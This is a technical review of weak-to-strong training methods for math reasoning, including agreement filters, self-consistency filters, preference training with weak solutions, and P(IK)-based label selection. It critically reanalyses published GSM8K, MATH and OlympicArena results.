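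We can estimate the purity of the agreement filter before this addition from other numbers in the paper. Gemma-2b and the student agreed on 448 of 6,000 questions, and the researchers added 552 to make 1,000. Gemma-2b solved 304 of those 1,000 questions correctly, and 644 of all 6,000. If the added questions were typical of those on which the models disagreed, about 38 of the 304 correct solutions came from them and about 266 from the original 448, which gives a purity of about 59%. The same calculation for Mistral-7b gives about 63%.

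These values are far above the 24% in the illustration, mainly because some problems are easy for both models and others are hard for both, so their successes were not independent. If they had been, both models would have been right on about 80 of the 6,000 questions, given Gemma-2b's accuracy on them, but the actual number seems to have been more than three times that. The models also gave the same answer to about 4% of the questions they both got wrong, so the guess of 6% for c was reasonable.

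Requiring the two models to agree raises the share of kept solutions that are correct, but it also discards many correct ones. The filter kept only about 41% of Gemma-2b's correct solutions to MATH problems, and these probably came from the easier problems.

### Gains on grade-school problems

Yang and colleagues report the following scores on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The filtered students have gone through both rounds, and the strong ceiling is 72.0%.

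| | Llama2-7b | Gemma-2b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 33.8% | 25.2% | 59.5% |
| Student, unfiltered training | 42.4% | 29.0% | 61.3% |
| Student, filtered weak solutions | 57.5% | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| Student, filtered own solutions | 63.8% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| Student, both | 62.6% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| Student, untrained, four weak examples in prompt | 59.1% | 56.5% | 61.6% |

The most striking result is for Gemma-2b. Unfiltered training brought the student to 29.0% accuracy, barely above its supervisor, while the best filtered version reached 60.1%. The paper presents this as a 31-point gain from a supervisor that is wrong three times out of four.

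Most of this gain only recovered accuracy that the student had lost in unfiltered training. The last row of the table shows that the student already scored 56.5% with four of Gemma-2b's solutions in its prompt and no training. Unfiltered training brought it well below that score, and filtered training improved on it by only 3.6 points. With Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, the best filtered version beat prompting alone by 4.7 and 6.8 points.

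For Gemma-2b, the results separate the steps that led to 60.1%:

| Llama2-70b with Gemma-2b as supervisor | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No examples and no training | 18.4% |
| Four weak examples in the prompt | 56.5% |
| Trained on all the solutions it wrote with that prompt | 58.6% |
| Trained only on those whose answers matched the supervisor's | 59.2% |
| After a second round | 60.1% |

The agreement filter accounts for 0.6 points of the first round's improvement, or eight test questions. Almost all of the improvement came from four examples that may have been wrong.

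The student probably learned little mathematics from those examples. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, gives it a GSM8K score of 56.8%, almost the same as its score with Gemma-2b's solutions in the prompt. The student could already solve these problems, and the examples seem to have prompted it to write out its steps and mark its answer in the expected way.

The choice of prompt examples mattered more than the filter. With four carefully selected examples, the untrained student scored 64.1%, higher than any version that used Gemma-2b for filtering. One round of filtering and training on its own solutions then raised its score to 64.8%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that good examples are hard to find without correct answers, so this prompt is not a fair comparison in a real weak-to-strong setting. The result still shows how much a single random draw of four examples can affect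 a comparison.

### Agreement compared with an answer key

Yang and colleagues also compared their filter with an answer key on GSM8K. The scores are for one round of training.

| Supervisor | Solutions written by | All kept | Agreement filter | Answer-key filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | Supervisor | 42.4% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Llama2-7b | Student | 59.1% | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2b | Supervisor | 29.0% | 42.9% | 46.4% |
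| Gemma-2b | Student | 58.6% | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7b | Supervisor | 61.3% | 66.0% | 67.6% |
| Mistral-7b | Student | 62.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |

On the supervisors' solutions, filtering by agreement achieved between 74% and 96% of the gain from filtering with the answer key, without using any true answers. This is the study's best evidence for the filter, because only the selection of solutions changes, while their source and the student stay the same.

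Filtering the student's own solutions by agreement added 0.6 to 3.1 points, while filtering them with the answer key added 4.3 to 5.3. The difference was largest with Gemma-2b as the supervisor, probably because a poor supervisor matches so few of the correct answers. The student was right on more than half the questions, and an answer key would keep all of those. Agreement can keep a correct solution only where the supervisor is also right, and Gemma-2b was right on about a quarter of them.

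With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the two filtered training sets in the table's agreement column cover the same questions and contain the same final answers, but the student scored 42.9% after training on Gemma-2b's solutions and 59.2% after training on its own. Although 88% of the final answers in Gemma-2b's filtered solutions were correct, the student trained on them did 14 points worse than the untrained student with examples in its prompt. Removing wrong final answers therefore did not remove all the harm.

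### Faulty steps in the kept solutions

Errors in the intermediate steps are an obvious possible explanation. GPT-4o graded samples of up to 1,000 kept solutions from each source and accepted a solution only if it found no mistake in any step.

| Benchmark and supervisor | Correct final answers | Sound steps, supervisor's solutions | Sound steps, student's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 89.8% | 72.5% | 76.5% |
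| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 88.0% | 73.1% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 92.4% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 46.1% | 32.0% | 39.2% |

On GSM8K, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the kept solutions contained a mistake. On MATH with Llama2-7b, about two thirds of the supervisor's kept solutions contained one.

But step correctness was almost the same in the two sets of solutions (73.1% and 73.8%), so it doesn't explain the 16-point difference between the two Gemma-2b versions. Yang and colleagues point to the advantage of training on text that resembles the student's own, but writing style alone is an unlikely cause, because Gemma-2b had learned to write solutions from reference ones, and the strong ceiling model scored 72.0% after training on reference solutions.

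Another possibility is that Gemma-2b's mistakes do more damage than the same number of the student's own, because fine-tuning changes the student most where the text is unfamiliar. GPT-4o's grades also record only whether a solution contains a mistake, so they may miss differences in how serious the mistakes are.

The grading is imprecise. For one of the diluted MATH sets, GPT-4o judged 25.6% of the student's solutions free of mistakes, although only 25.3% had the right final answer. Either the sample was slightly unrepresentative or GPT-4o passed some wrong solutions.

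### Very small training sets on MATH

On MATH, the filter left so little data that the size of the training set became a separate problem. The next table gives scores on the 500-question test before the researchers added any questions. The strong ceiling is 17.8%.

| | Llama2-7b | Gemma-2b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 4.4% | 11.6% | 13.6% |
| Student, untrained, four weak examples in prompt | 11.4% | 12.6% | 11.8% |
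| Student, all 6,000 weak solutions | 5.8% | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| Student, agreed weak solutions | 10.8% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| Student, agreed own solutions | 11.8% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Student, both | 14.0% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Student, weak solutions chosen by answer key | – | 15.6% | 16.6% |

Unfiltered training on hard problems seems to achieve little, but it does not reliably make the student worse than its supervisor. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is inadequate for hard reasoning tasks because the student did worse than its supervisor when that supervisor was Gemma-2b. But the difference was only eight questions, and with the other two supervisors the student did slightly better than its supervisor. Shi and colleagues also found an improvement on MATH with DeepSeek models, where the student scored 27.2% and its supervisor 23.8%.

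Small training sets worked well when the answers were right. Filtering by the answer key kept 644 of Gemma-2b's solutions and 861 of Mistral-7b's, and students trained on these sets beat students trained on all 6,000 solutions by 5.6 and 2.2 points. Filtering by agreement kept 448 questions with Gemma-2b and 584 with Mistral-7b, but only about 60% of the answers were correct. With Mistral-7b, two of the three filtered versions did worse than unfiltered training. When the supervisor is already close to the student's level, filtering seems to hurt more by shrinking the training set than it helps by removing errors, although the differences are again only a few questions.

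Adding random questions had no consistent effect. The additions brought the sets to 1,000 questions for Gemma-2b and 2,000 for Mistral-7b:

| Training solutions | Gemma-2b, agreed only | Gemma-2b, with additions | Mistral-7b, agreed only | Mistral-7b, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's | 11.0% | 10.8% | 12.4% | 14.8% |
| Student's own | 11.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Both | 13.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.8% |

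The paper's main results use the larger sets, so its best MATH result for Gemma-2b, 15.6%, does not test the agreement filter. The models had disagreed on more than half of the questions in that training set. Adding such questions lowered the score of Mistral-7b's student from 15.6% to 13.6%, below unfiltered training. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many of these changes may be due to chance.

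In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off between purity and quantity more systematically. They trained a Llama-3 8B model on its own solutions to MATH problems, keeping a question only if the most common answer made up a large enough share of the model's attempts. Raising the required share from 10% to 50% reduced the set from 6,700 preference pairs to 1,800 and raised the model's score from 15.4% to 17.4%. At 70% the pairs were better still, but only about 700 remained, and the score fell to 14.8%.

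### Using the weak model's mistakes as rejected answers

Stage I throws away every question on which the models disagree. Stage II brings many of them back as preference pairs.

Preference training starts from the version of the student trained on both kinds of solution. This version was not always the most accurate, but its answers were the most varied, and preference training needs different solutions to compare. Yang and colleagues drew ten solutions per question from the students supervised by Llama2-7b and grouped those with similar wording. The version trained only on its own solutions wrote essentially the same solution all ten times on 37% of questions, compared with 8% for the version trained on both. The version trained on both was also more likely to be right at least once in ten attempts on GSM8K (86.3% against 81.1%).

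The procedure for each question is as follows:

1. The student writes ten solutions. If fewer than six share a final answer, the question drops out.
2. Otherwise, the most common answer counts as correct.
3. If the weak solution has that answer, it becomes the preferred response, and one of the student's solutions with a different answer becomes the rejected one.
4. If the weak solution has a different answer, it becomes the rejected response, and one of the student's solutions with the most common answer becomes the preferred one.

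The student's confidence replaces the answer key, so the student's misjudgements become errors in the training data. If most of the student's attempts are wrong and the supervisor is right, the preference pair trains the student to avoid the correct solution. If both models make the same mistake, the supervisor's wrong solution becomes the preferred response.

The researchers trained with DPO and with ORPO. The table gives the student's score before and after this stage.

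| Benchmark and supervisor | After Stage I | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 62.6% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 56.0% | 64.5% | 63.9% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 68.4% | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 14.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 14.2% | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| MATH, Mistral-7b | 14.8% | 13.4% | 17.0% |

On GSM8K, both methods helped with every supervisor. The largest gain was 8.5 points, with Gemma-2b. This partly reflects a low starting point, since the version trained only on its own solutions had already reached 60.1%. DPO added 4.4 points over that version.

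On MATH, ORPO improved all three students by 5 to 11 questions out of 500, and DPO made all three worse by 7 to 13. Each change is small enough to be chance, but each method's effect was in the same direction with every supervisor.

Yang and colleagues also report that the ORPO students beat the strong ceiling on the hardest MATH problems, levels 4 and 5. All three scored below the 17.8% ceiling on the whole test, so they must have done worse than the ceiling model on easier problems. On GSM8K, Mistral-7b's student beat the ceiling by three questions, but the ceiling was not very high. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained the chat version of Llama2-70b with the true answers and reached 81.6% on GSM8K, almost 10 points above that ceiling.

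### Why DPO can lower accuracy

DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred and rejected responses change relative to each other:

loss = − log σ(β [log r(preferred) − log r(rejected)])

Here r is a response's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly differences in r affect the loss. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred solution and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth. The loss falls because the preferred solution has become more likely relative to the rejected one, even though the model is now only half as likely to write it. The lost probability goes to other text, which may be worse than either solution.

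In Pang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, preferred solutions became less likely during training with plain DPO, and the model scored 61.8%. Adding a term that rewards the model for giving preferred solutions a high probability made those solutions more likely, and the model scored 73.1% after training on the same pairs. The fine-tuning loss in ORPO plays a similar role.

Yang and colleagues attribute DPO's losses on MATH to the missing term. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same plain DPO raised every score on GSM8K. The pairs for MATH were probably also less reliable, because a student that solves about 14% of the problems will often be confident in a wrong answer, which the procedure then treats as correct.

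### Pairs without any weak solutions

To test whether the weak solutions were necessary, the researchers built pairs from the student's solutions alone, with the most common answer preferred over less common ones. With Llama2-7b as the original supervisor, DPO on these pairs changed the GSM8K score from 62.6% to 62.4%. The pairs that included weak solutions had raised it to 66.2%.

The difference of 3.8 points, or 50 questions, is the strongest sign in the study that weak solutions add something the student could not supply itself. Yang and colleagues explain that preferring common answers over rare ones only reinforces choices the student already tends to make. The supervisor's errors give the student different mistakes to move away from.

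However, the test covered one supervisor, one benchmark and one training method. Prasad and colleagues obtained large gains from preference pairs that the model generated itself. Two rounds of training without access to correct answers raised Llama-3 8B from 41.2% to 63.9% on GSM8K and from 14.5% to 19.7% on MATH. Part of the gain came from fine-tuning in general, since training on the model's most common answers without preference pairs reached 56.7% and 17.0%, about 7 and 3 points lower.

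Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Prasad and colleagues compared the most common answer with the least common one, gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in votes, and added the same kind of probability term as Pang and colleagues. Their model also started without fine-tuning on the task, while the student in the weak-to-strong experiment had already been through two rounds. The weighting can't be the main reason, because the method still reached 62.6% on GSM8K without it.

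Later work supports the idea that a weak model can provide useful pairs even when neither response is very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a student learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, however good the preferred one is. An eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model was trained on pairs whose preferred responses came from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. It scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official version, whose preferred responses came from much stronger models. When a small Llama model wrote the preferred responses instead, the student gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, although the Llama model was worse than the student on that benchmark.

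This suggests that the supervisor's particular errors may matter less than a clear contrast between better and worse solutions. Replacing the supervisor's solutions in Stage II with equally poor ones from an unrelated model would test this directly.

### A harder test with newer models

Yang and colleagues also tried Llama3-70b. On GSM8K and MATH, examples in the prompt brought out most of the model's ability, and training added little or made the model worse. They therefore switched to OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems from several disciplines, with 6,020 training questions and 313 test questions. The supervisor was Llama3-8b-instruct, without extra training on the task.

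| | Score | Correct out of 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 11.8% | 37 |
| Llama3-70b, four weak examples in prompt | 8.6% | 27 |
| Unfiltered training | 12.5% | 39 |
| Agreed weak solutions, one round | 12.8% | 40 |
| Agreed weak solutions, two rounds | 13.1% | 41 |
| Agreed own solutions, two rounds | 11.5% | 36 |
| Both, two rounds | 11.8% | 37 |
| After Stage II | 15.7% | 49 |

The paper reports a gain of 3.19 points over unfiltered training, or ten more questions answered correctly. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, so this is weak evidence that the method works on harder problems. In the first round, the filter alone added one correct answer, though it used only 746 training examples instead of 6,020.

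The supervisor's solutions were more useful than the student's own in this experiment, the reverse of the result on GSM8K with Gemma-2b, probably because the student, when prompted, was less accurate than its supervisor. The best solutions to train on therefore depend on which model is better at the task before training, and a researcher without correct answers may not know that.

*SwS* (2025) uses a looser form of agreement. This reinforcement-learning method generates new problems of the kinds a model gets wrong, and in one experiment a teacher generally weaker than the student labelled them. The filter removed problems on which the student consistently disagreed with the teacher's answer, and kept those on which the student struggled but the teacher seemed reliable. The student improved, which the paper attributes to the filter.

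This version keeps harder questions than a single comparison of answers would, because the student only has to reach the teacher's answer some of the time. It removes wrong answers that the student never produces, but wrong answers that the student sometimes produces can pass. The filter therefore gives little protection against active wrong labels, which do the most damage in reinforcement learning.

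## Keeping answers the weak model repeats, and the hard questions this removes

A self-consistency filter needs only the weak supervisor, which answers each question several times, whereas an agreement filter needs two models. A question stays in the training set if a large enough share of the attempts end in the same answer. With ten attempts at the roommates problem and a threshold of 70%, the question stays if eight attempts end in the same answer, whether that is 25 or 15, and that answer becomes its label.

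The filter selects for repetition, which is only indirectly related to correctness. If the weak model answers a question correctly half the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the chance that at least seven of ten attempts agree is about 17%. If it gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, the chance is about 88%. The filter therefore usually discards the first kind of question and keeps the second. It can still raise the share of kept answers that are correct if such repeated errors are rare enough.

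### An earlier filter based on entropy

Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, had the supervisor answer several versions of each question. They reordered the options of multiple-choice questions and used GPT-4o to reword the others. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the answers:

entropy = − Σ p log p

Here p is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers match, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The filter keeps the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. On all four datasets, labels became less accurate as entropy rose.

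Their second method, reweighting, keeps every question but multiplies the loss on each answer by a weight:

weight = exp(p / 0.2) / Σ exp(p′ / 0.2)

The sum runs over the different answers to the question, and p′ is each answer's share. With an eight-to-two split, the common answer gets a weight of 0.95 and the rare one 0.05. Because the rare answer also appears less often, it accounts for about 1% of the total weight on that question, compared with 20% in ordinary training.

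Three of the four datasets were multiple-choice or two-way tasks: HellaSwag (everyday situations), MMLU (exam questions) and ETHICS (moral judgements). The fourth was GSM8K, where the prompt required the answer before the explanation, so the models could not use the written steps to reach the answer. No model scored above 13% on GSM8K. When Mistral-7B supervised Llama3-8B, the supervisor scored 11.6%. The student scored 9.2% after unfiltered training, 10.5% with the filter and 12.4% with reweighting. Part of the student's gain came from the additional versions of each question. With equal amounts of data, it scored 9.6% with the filter and 10.8% with reweighting.

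The bare-answer test by Shi and colleagues suggests that such results are weak evidence about worked solutions. The student finished just below its supervisor on GSM8K, although training on correct bare answers would have raised it to a ceiling of 30.9%. The paper reports the same pattern for MATH, but that result is unusable because the supervisor and ceiling scores are identical to those for GSM8K, and 30.93% is not a possible score on a 500-question test.

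### Filtering worked solutions

The main experiments by Shi and colleagues used full worked solutions and two pairs of models. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B Base. The researchers did not train the supervisors further. The training questions were the ones Yang and colleagues had used for their students.

The supervisor wrote ten solutions to each question, and its most common final answer became the label. The researchers then trained students on the questions that passed each threshold. The table shows the students' scores on the GSM8K test and the 500-question MATH test.

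| | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.8% | 23.8% | 48.4% | 11.4% |
| Unfiltered training | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| Threshold 30% | 79.4% | 27.2% | 68.7% | 21.2% |
| Threshold 40% | 79.5% | 29.8% | 71.0% | 19.6% |
| Threshold 50% | 79.0% | 30.0% | 69.7% | 17.6% |
| Threshold 60% | 80.1% | 31.4% | 70.4% | 15.8% |
| Threshold 70% | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 16.4% |
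| Threshold 80% | 80.1% | 33.2% | 69.1% | 15.0% |
| Threshold 90% | 80.1% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 12.0% |
| Threshold 100% | 78.2% | 22.6% | 67.6% | – |
| Strong ceiling | 80.4% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 19.6% |

The paper's main text gives 18.2% for the Llama 3 student's unfiltered score on MATH, but this is a slip. The same sentence gives a PGR of 36.17%, which matches the 27.2% in the appendix:

(27.2 − 23.8) / (33.2 − 23.8) = 36.17%

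A score of 18.2% would mean a PGR of about −60%. The complete method, which ends at 35.2%, therefore gained 8 points on this benchmark, not 17.

Purity rose steadily with the threshold, but the students' accuracy did not. On MATH, the Llama 3 student improved up to a threshold of 70%, but its accuracy fell to 22.6%, below its supervisor's, when all ten attempts had to agree. The DeepSeek student did best at a threshold of 30% and had lost its whole gain by 60%. On GSM8K, the choice of threshold mattered less. The Llama 3 student's scores at thresholds from 30% to 90% differed by only 1.3 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

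In three of the four columns, the mildest threshold, 30%, brought most or all of the gain. On GSM8K with Llama 3, for example, it brought 4.2 of the 5.1 points. This threshold removes only questions on which the supervisor's answers are widely scattered, so much of this gain may come from using the most common of ten answers as the label. The unfiltered student seems to have learned from a single attempt at each question. Training a student on the most common answer to every question, with no threshold, would have separated the effect of choosing labels this way from the effect of removing questions.

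### Why stricter filtering stops helping

Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of hard questions. On MATH, the average difficulty level in the training set fell from 3.48 out of 5 without a filter to 2.66 when all ten attempts had to agree. The share of counting and probability questions also fell, from 10.79% to 4.31%, because the supervisor's answers varied more on that topic.

A strict filter improves the labels, but the student then sees mostly easy questions and must rely more on what Lang and colleagues call coverage expansion to handle hard ones. Other filters have the same bias. When Fan and colleagues removed wrong answers, they lost mainly long solutions to hard problems. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) found that learned scores also favour easy questions, though they count this as a possible advantage.

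Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because a stricter threshold also leaves fewer questions. Shi and colleagues did not compare their filtered sets with random sets of the same size, or report whether the students did worse mainly on hard test questions. Hard questions are also not always necessary. Yu and colleagues found that students improved by training on problems they could already solve, though the solutions came from a model that reasoned at length.

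### Returning the discarded questions

To recover some of the questions that the filter discarded, the researchers have the student answer them in a second stage. After the first stage, the student is usually better than its supervisor and may be able to solve some of them. It writes several solutions to each question, and a second self-consistency filter keeps the solutions whose answer appears often enough. The researchers add these to the first training set, then train a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set. This brought back some hard questions and neglected topics, although the average difficulty remained below the original 3.48.

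The next table gives the best scores from each stage, with PGR in brackets.

| | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered training | 75.2% (7%) | 27.2% (36%) | 62.4% (51%) | 16.8% (66%) |
| Best after first stage | 80.3% (99%) | 34.4% (113%) | 71.1% (83%) | 21.2% (120%) |
| Best after second stage | 81.5% (121%) | 35.2% (121%) | 72.9% (90%) | 21.8% (127%) |
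| Thresholds for the best result | 60%, then 60% | 70%, then 80% | 70%, then 70% | 30%, then 40% |

The second stage beat the first stage alone in 40 of the 60 combinations of thresholds the researchers tried, although they describe it as a consistent improvement. On GSM8K, it helped in all 16 combinations with Llama 3 and in 12 of 16 with DeepSeek. On MATH, it helped in 8 of 13 with DeepSeek but only 4 of 15 with Llama 3.

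The clearest gains came where the first filter had been too strict. With DeepSeek on MATH, a first threshold of 50% left the student at 16.8% on the full test of 5,000 questions. Training also on the student's consistent answers to the discarded questions raised this to 20.5%, or more than 180 additional correct answers, which is too large a gain to be chance. With the better first threshold of 30%, the best second stage added only 1.3 points.

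To test whether the second filter was necessary, the researchers also added all of the student's answers to the discarded questions, consistent or not. The table shows the results for Llama 3 on GSM8K. The last column averages results over the four second-stage thresholds tried in each row.

| First threshold | First stage only | All answers added | Consistent answers added, best threshold | Consistent answers added, average |
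|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 80.0% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 80.8% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 79.6% | 80.7% | 80.5% |

Without the second filter, the added answers lowered the score or left it unchanged. The paper compares this version with the best version with the filter in each row, which exaggerates the filter's benefit. Compared with the average of the versions with the filter instead, the benefit was about 0.5 to 2.2 points, and the filter raised the score in every row.

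Shi and colleagues also tried a third round with the DeepSeek models, again having the latest student answer the questions still left out. On each benchmark, only one of the three thresholds they tried improved on the second stage. The best scores were 73.8% on GSM8K and 22.4% on MATH, gains of 11 and 3 questions, so repeating the process seems to bring diminishing returns.

### Scores above the strong ceiling

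In three of the four experiments, the best student beat the strong ceiling by 10 to 15 questions, so its PGR exceeds 100%. This does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the ceiling model was trained on reference solutions that may have suited it poorly. It might have scored higher if trained on model-written solutions with correct answers.

Each of those students was also the best of 20 to 24 versions trained with different thresholds, while each experiment has a single ceiling score. Picking the highest of many scores favours lucky results.

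### Choosing a threshold without the answers

The headline results use the thresholds that gave the best test scores, which a researcher without correct answers could not have identified. A wrong threshold can remove the entire benefit of the first stage. On MATH, the best first threshold was 70% for Llama 3 and 30% for DeepSeek. If the two were swapped, the Llama 3 student would have scored 27.2%, the same as with unfiltered training, and the DeepSeek student would have scored 16.4%, slightly worse than without filtering.

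The supervisor's accuracy probably explains much of this difference. DeepSeek 7B Chat solved only 11% of the MATH test, so there were probably few questions on which it gave the same answer seven times out of ten. A rule that keeps a fixed share of the questions, like Guo and Yang's, would avoid very small training sets, but the right share might also depend on the supervisor. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the best thresholds vary widely between tasks and leave choosing them automatically to future work.

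Another problem with a low threshold is that it can keep questions whose top two answers are almost equally common. If four of ten attempts end in 25 and three in 15, a new set of attempts could easily change the label. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a filter that also requires the most common answer to lead the second most common by a set ratio. The filter removes close votes, but it doesn't remove wrong answers that win clearly.

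The method's gains were smaller on classification tasks. Shi and colleagues tested it on science questions, paraphrase detection and moral judgements, using the supervisor's scores for its own answers instead of repeated attempts. The best two-stage versions beat unfiltered training by about 1 point or less.

### Mistakes that the supervisor repeats

More attempts cannot solve the problem of systematic errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a question with two possible answers. If the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that a vote among m attempts differs from the answer the model favours is at most

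exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If ρ is 0.3, the wrong answer wins the vote at least 58% of the time with 11 attempts and more than 99.9% of the time with 101. Adding attempts therefore makes the label more stable but also more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that one generally cannot detect such errors from the votes alone.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer to factual questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Entropy could not detect the self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a randomly chosen inconsistent error had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right answer 88% of the time. For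 self-consistent errors the figure was 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Supervisors that reason at length may repeat their mistakes even more. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which kept the parameters the same. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same MATH-500 problem matched rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. It also rose on the other four benchmarks. However, the models made fewer mistakes when they reasoned. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning supervisor would therefore give a filter fewer errors to remove, but a larger share of those errors would probably pass.

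The second stage is especially prone to repeated errors because it uses the questions the supervisor found hardest. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply with difficulty. The student has also just learned from the supervisor's solutions, so if it learned to skip "twice", it will answer 15 consistently on similar problems, and the second filter will add more examples of the same mistake. Shi and colleagues report the difficulty of the questions they recovered but not how many of the student's answers to them were correct.

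Training can reverse the relationship between consistency and accuracy. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) took models trained to match a teacher's probabilities and tested them on unfamiliar problems. After one common form of this training, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 53% to 43% as agreement rose above 60%. With the paper's own method, accuracy rose from 60% to 89%. An agreement threshold that works for the supervisor may therefore be unsafe to use for the student.

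Repeating the second stage many times adds to the risk. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that models trained on their own majority answers can improve at first and then collapse. Shi and colleagues saw no collapse in their third round, but that was only one more round, and they retrained the original strong model each time instead of continuing from the last student.

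A second model may catch some of the errors that the supervisor repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This suggests keeping a question only if the supervisor repeats its answer and an unrelated model reaches the same one. Using both filters would probably remove even more hard questions. The 9.6% figure also comes from short factual answers, so the overlap could be larger on mathematics problems where a particular mistake is easy to make.

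## Letting the strong model judge what it should learn

The student can decide which weak labels to accept, which to replace with its own answers, and which to ignore. The more capable model then judges the labels, but its own blind spots also affect what it learns. Yang and colleagues relied on the student in this way when they treated its most common answer as correct in their preference pairs.

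The student's judgement can take several forms:

- **Predicting whether it can answer.** The student looks only at the question. If it expects to solve the roommates problem, its own answer of 25 can replace the supervisor's 15.
- **Checking a finished solution.** The student reads the supervisor's solution and accepts or rejects it as a whole.
- **Locating a wrong step.** The student points to "10 + 5", where the supervisor left out the doubling. Training could then use the text before that point.

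Self-verification is a model's checking of its own work. A student that replaces weak labels depends on it. A student that accepts or rejects the supervisor's solutions is instead checking another model's work, which models often do better than checking their own.

### Predicting whether the student knows the answer

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train the student to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer to a question (IK stands for "I know"). They have the student answer questions with known answers and record whether each response is right. The student then learns to predict from the question alone whether it will answer correctly. On the questions meant for weak-to-strong training, the student uses its own label where P(IK) is above 0.8 and the supervisor's label elsewhere.

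The supervisor's labels are probabilities that a statement is true, and the method smooths them before training:

smoothed label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the labels in the batch

The average gives more weight to questions the student represents in a similar way, and it includes the student's own labels on questions it is confident of answering correctly. If the supervisor gives a probability of 0.7 and the average is 0.1, the new label is 0.64. Smoothing can therefore move a label across 0.5 only if the supervisor's probability was between about 0.44 and 0.56.

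The method needs true labels, but they can come from another task. In the main experiments they came from ARC, a set of school science questions. The researchers tested the students on judging answers to science questions as true or false (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) and commonsense questions about a text (CosmosQA). The table gives accuracy for a student with 14 billion parameters and a supervisor with 1.8 billion. In the fourth column, the student learned to predict P(IK) but still trained on every weak label.

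| Test | Supervisor | Unfiltered training | With P(IK) training only | Full method | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

The full method scored about 2.5 points higher than unfiltered training on each test. But before the student replaced any labels, learning to predict P(IK) had already produced about three quarters of that gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extra training on data with true answers. With the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, the full method gained 2.8 to 5.4 points.

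None of these tasks requires a written solution. The nearest evidence about mathematics is a test of how well P(IK) separates the GSM8K questions the student can answer from those it cannot. After training on GSM8K itself, the score ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 69% of the time. After training on ARC, it did so 48% of the time on GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing, and 89% of the time on SciQ. Lang, Huang and Li say that P(IK) generalises to mathematics, among other areas, but the 48% result contradicts this.

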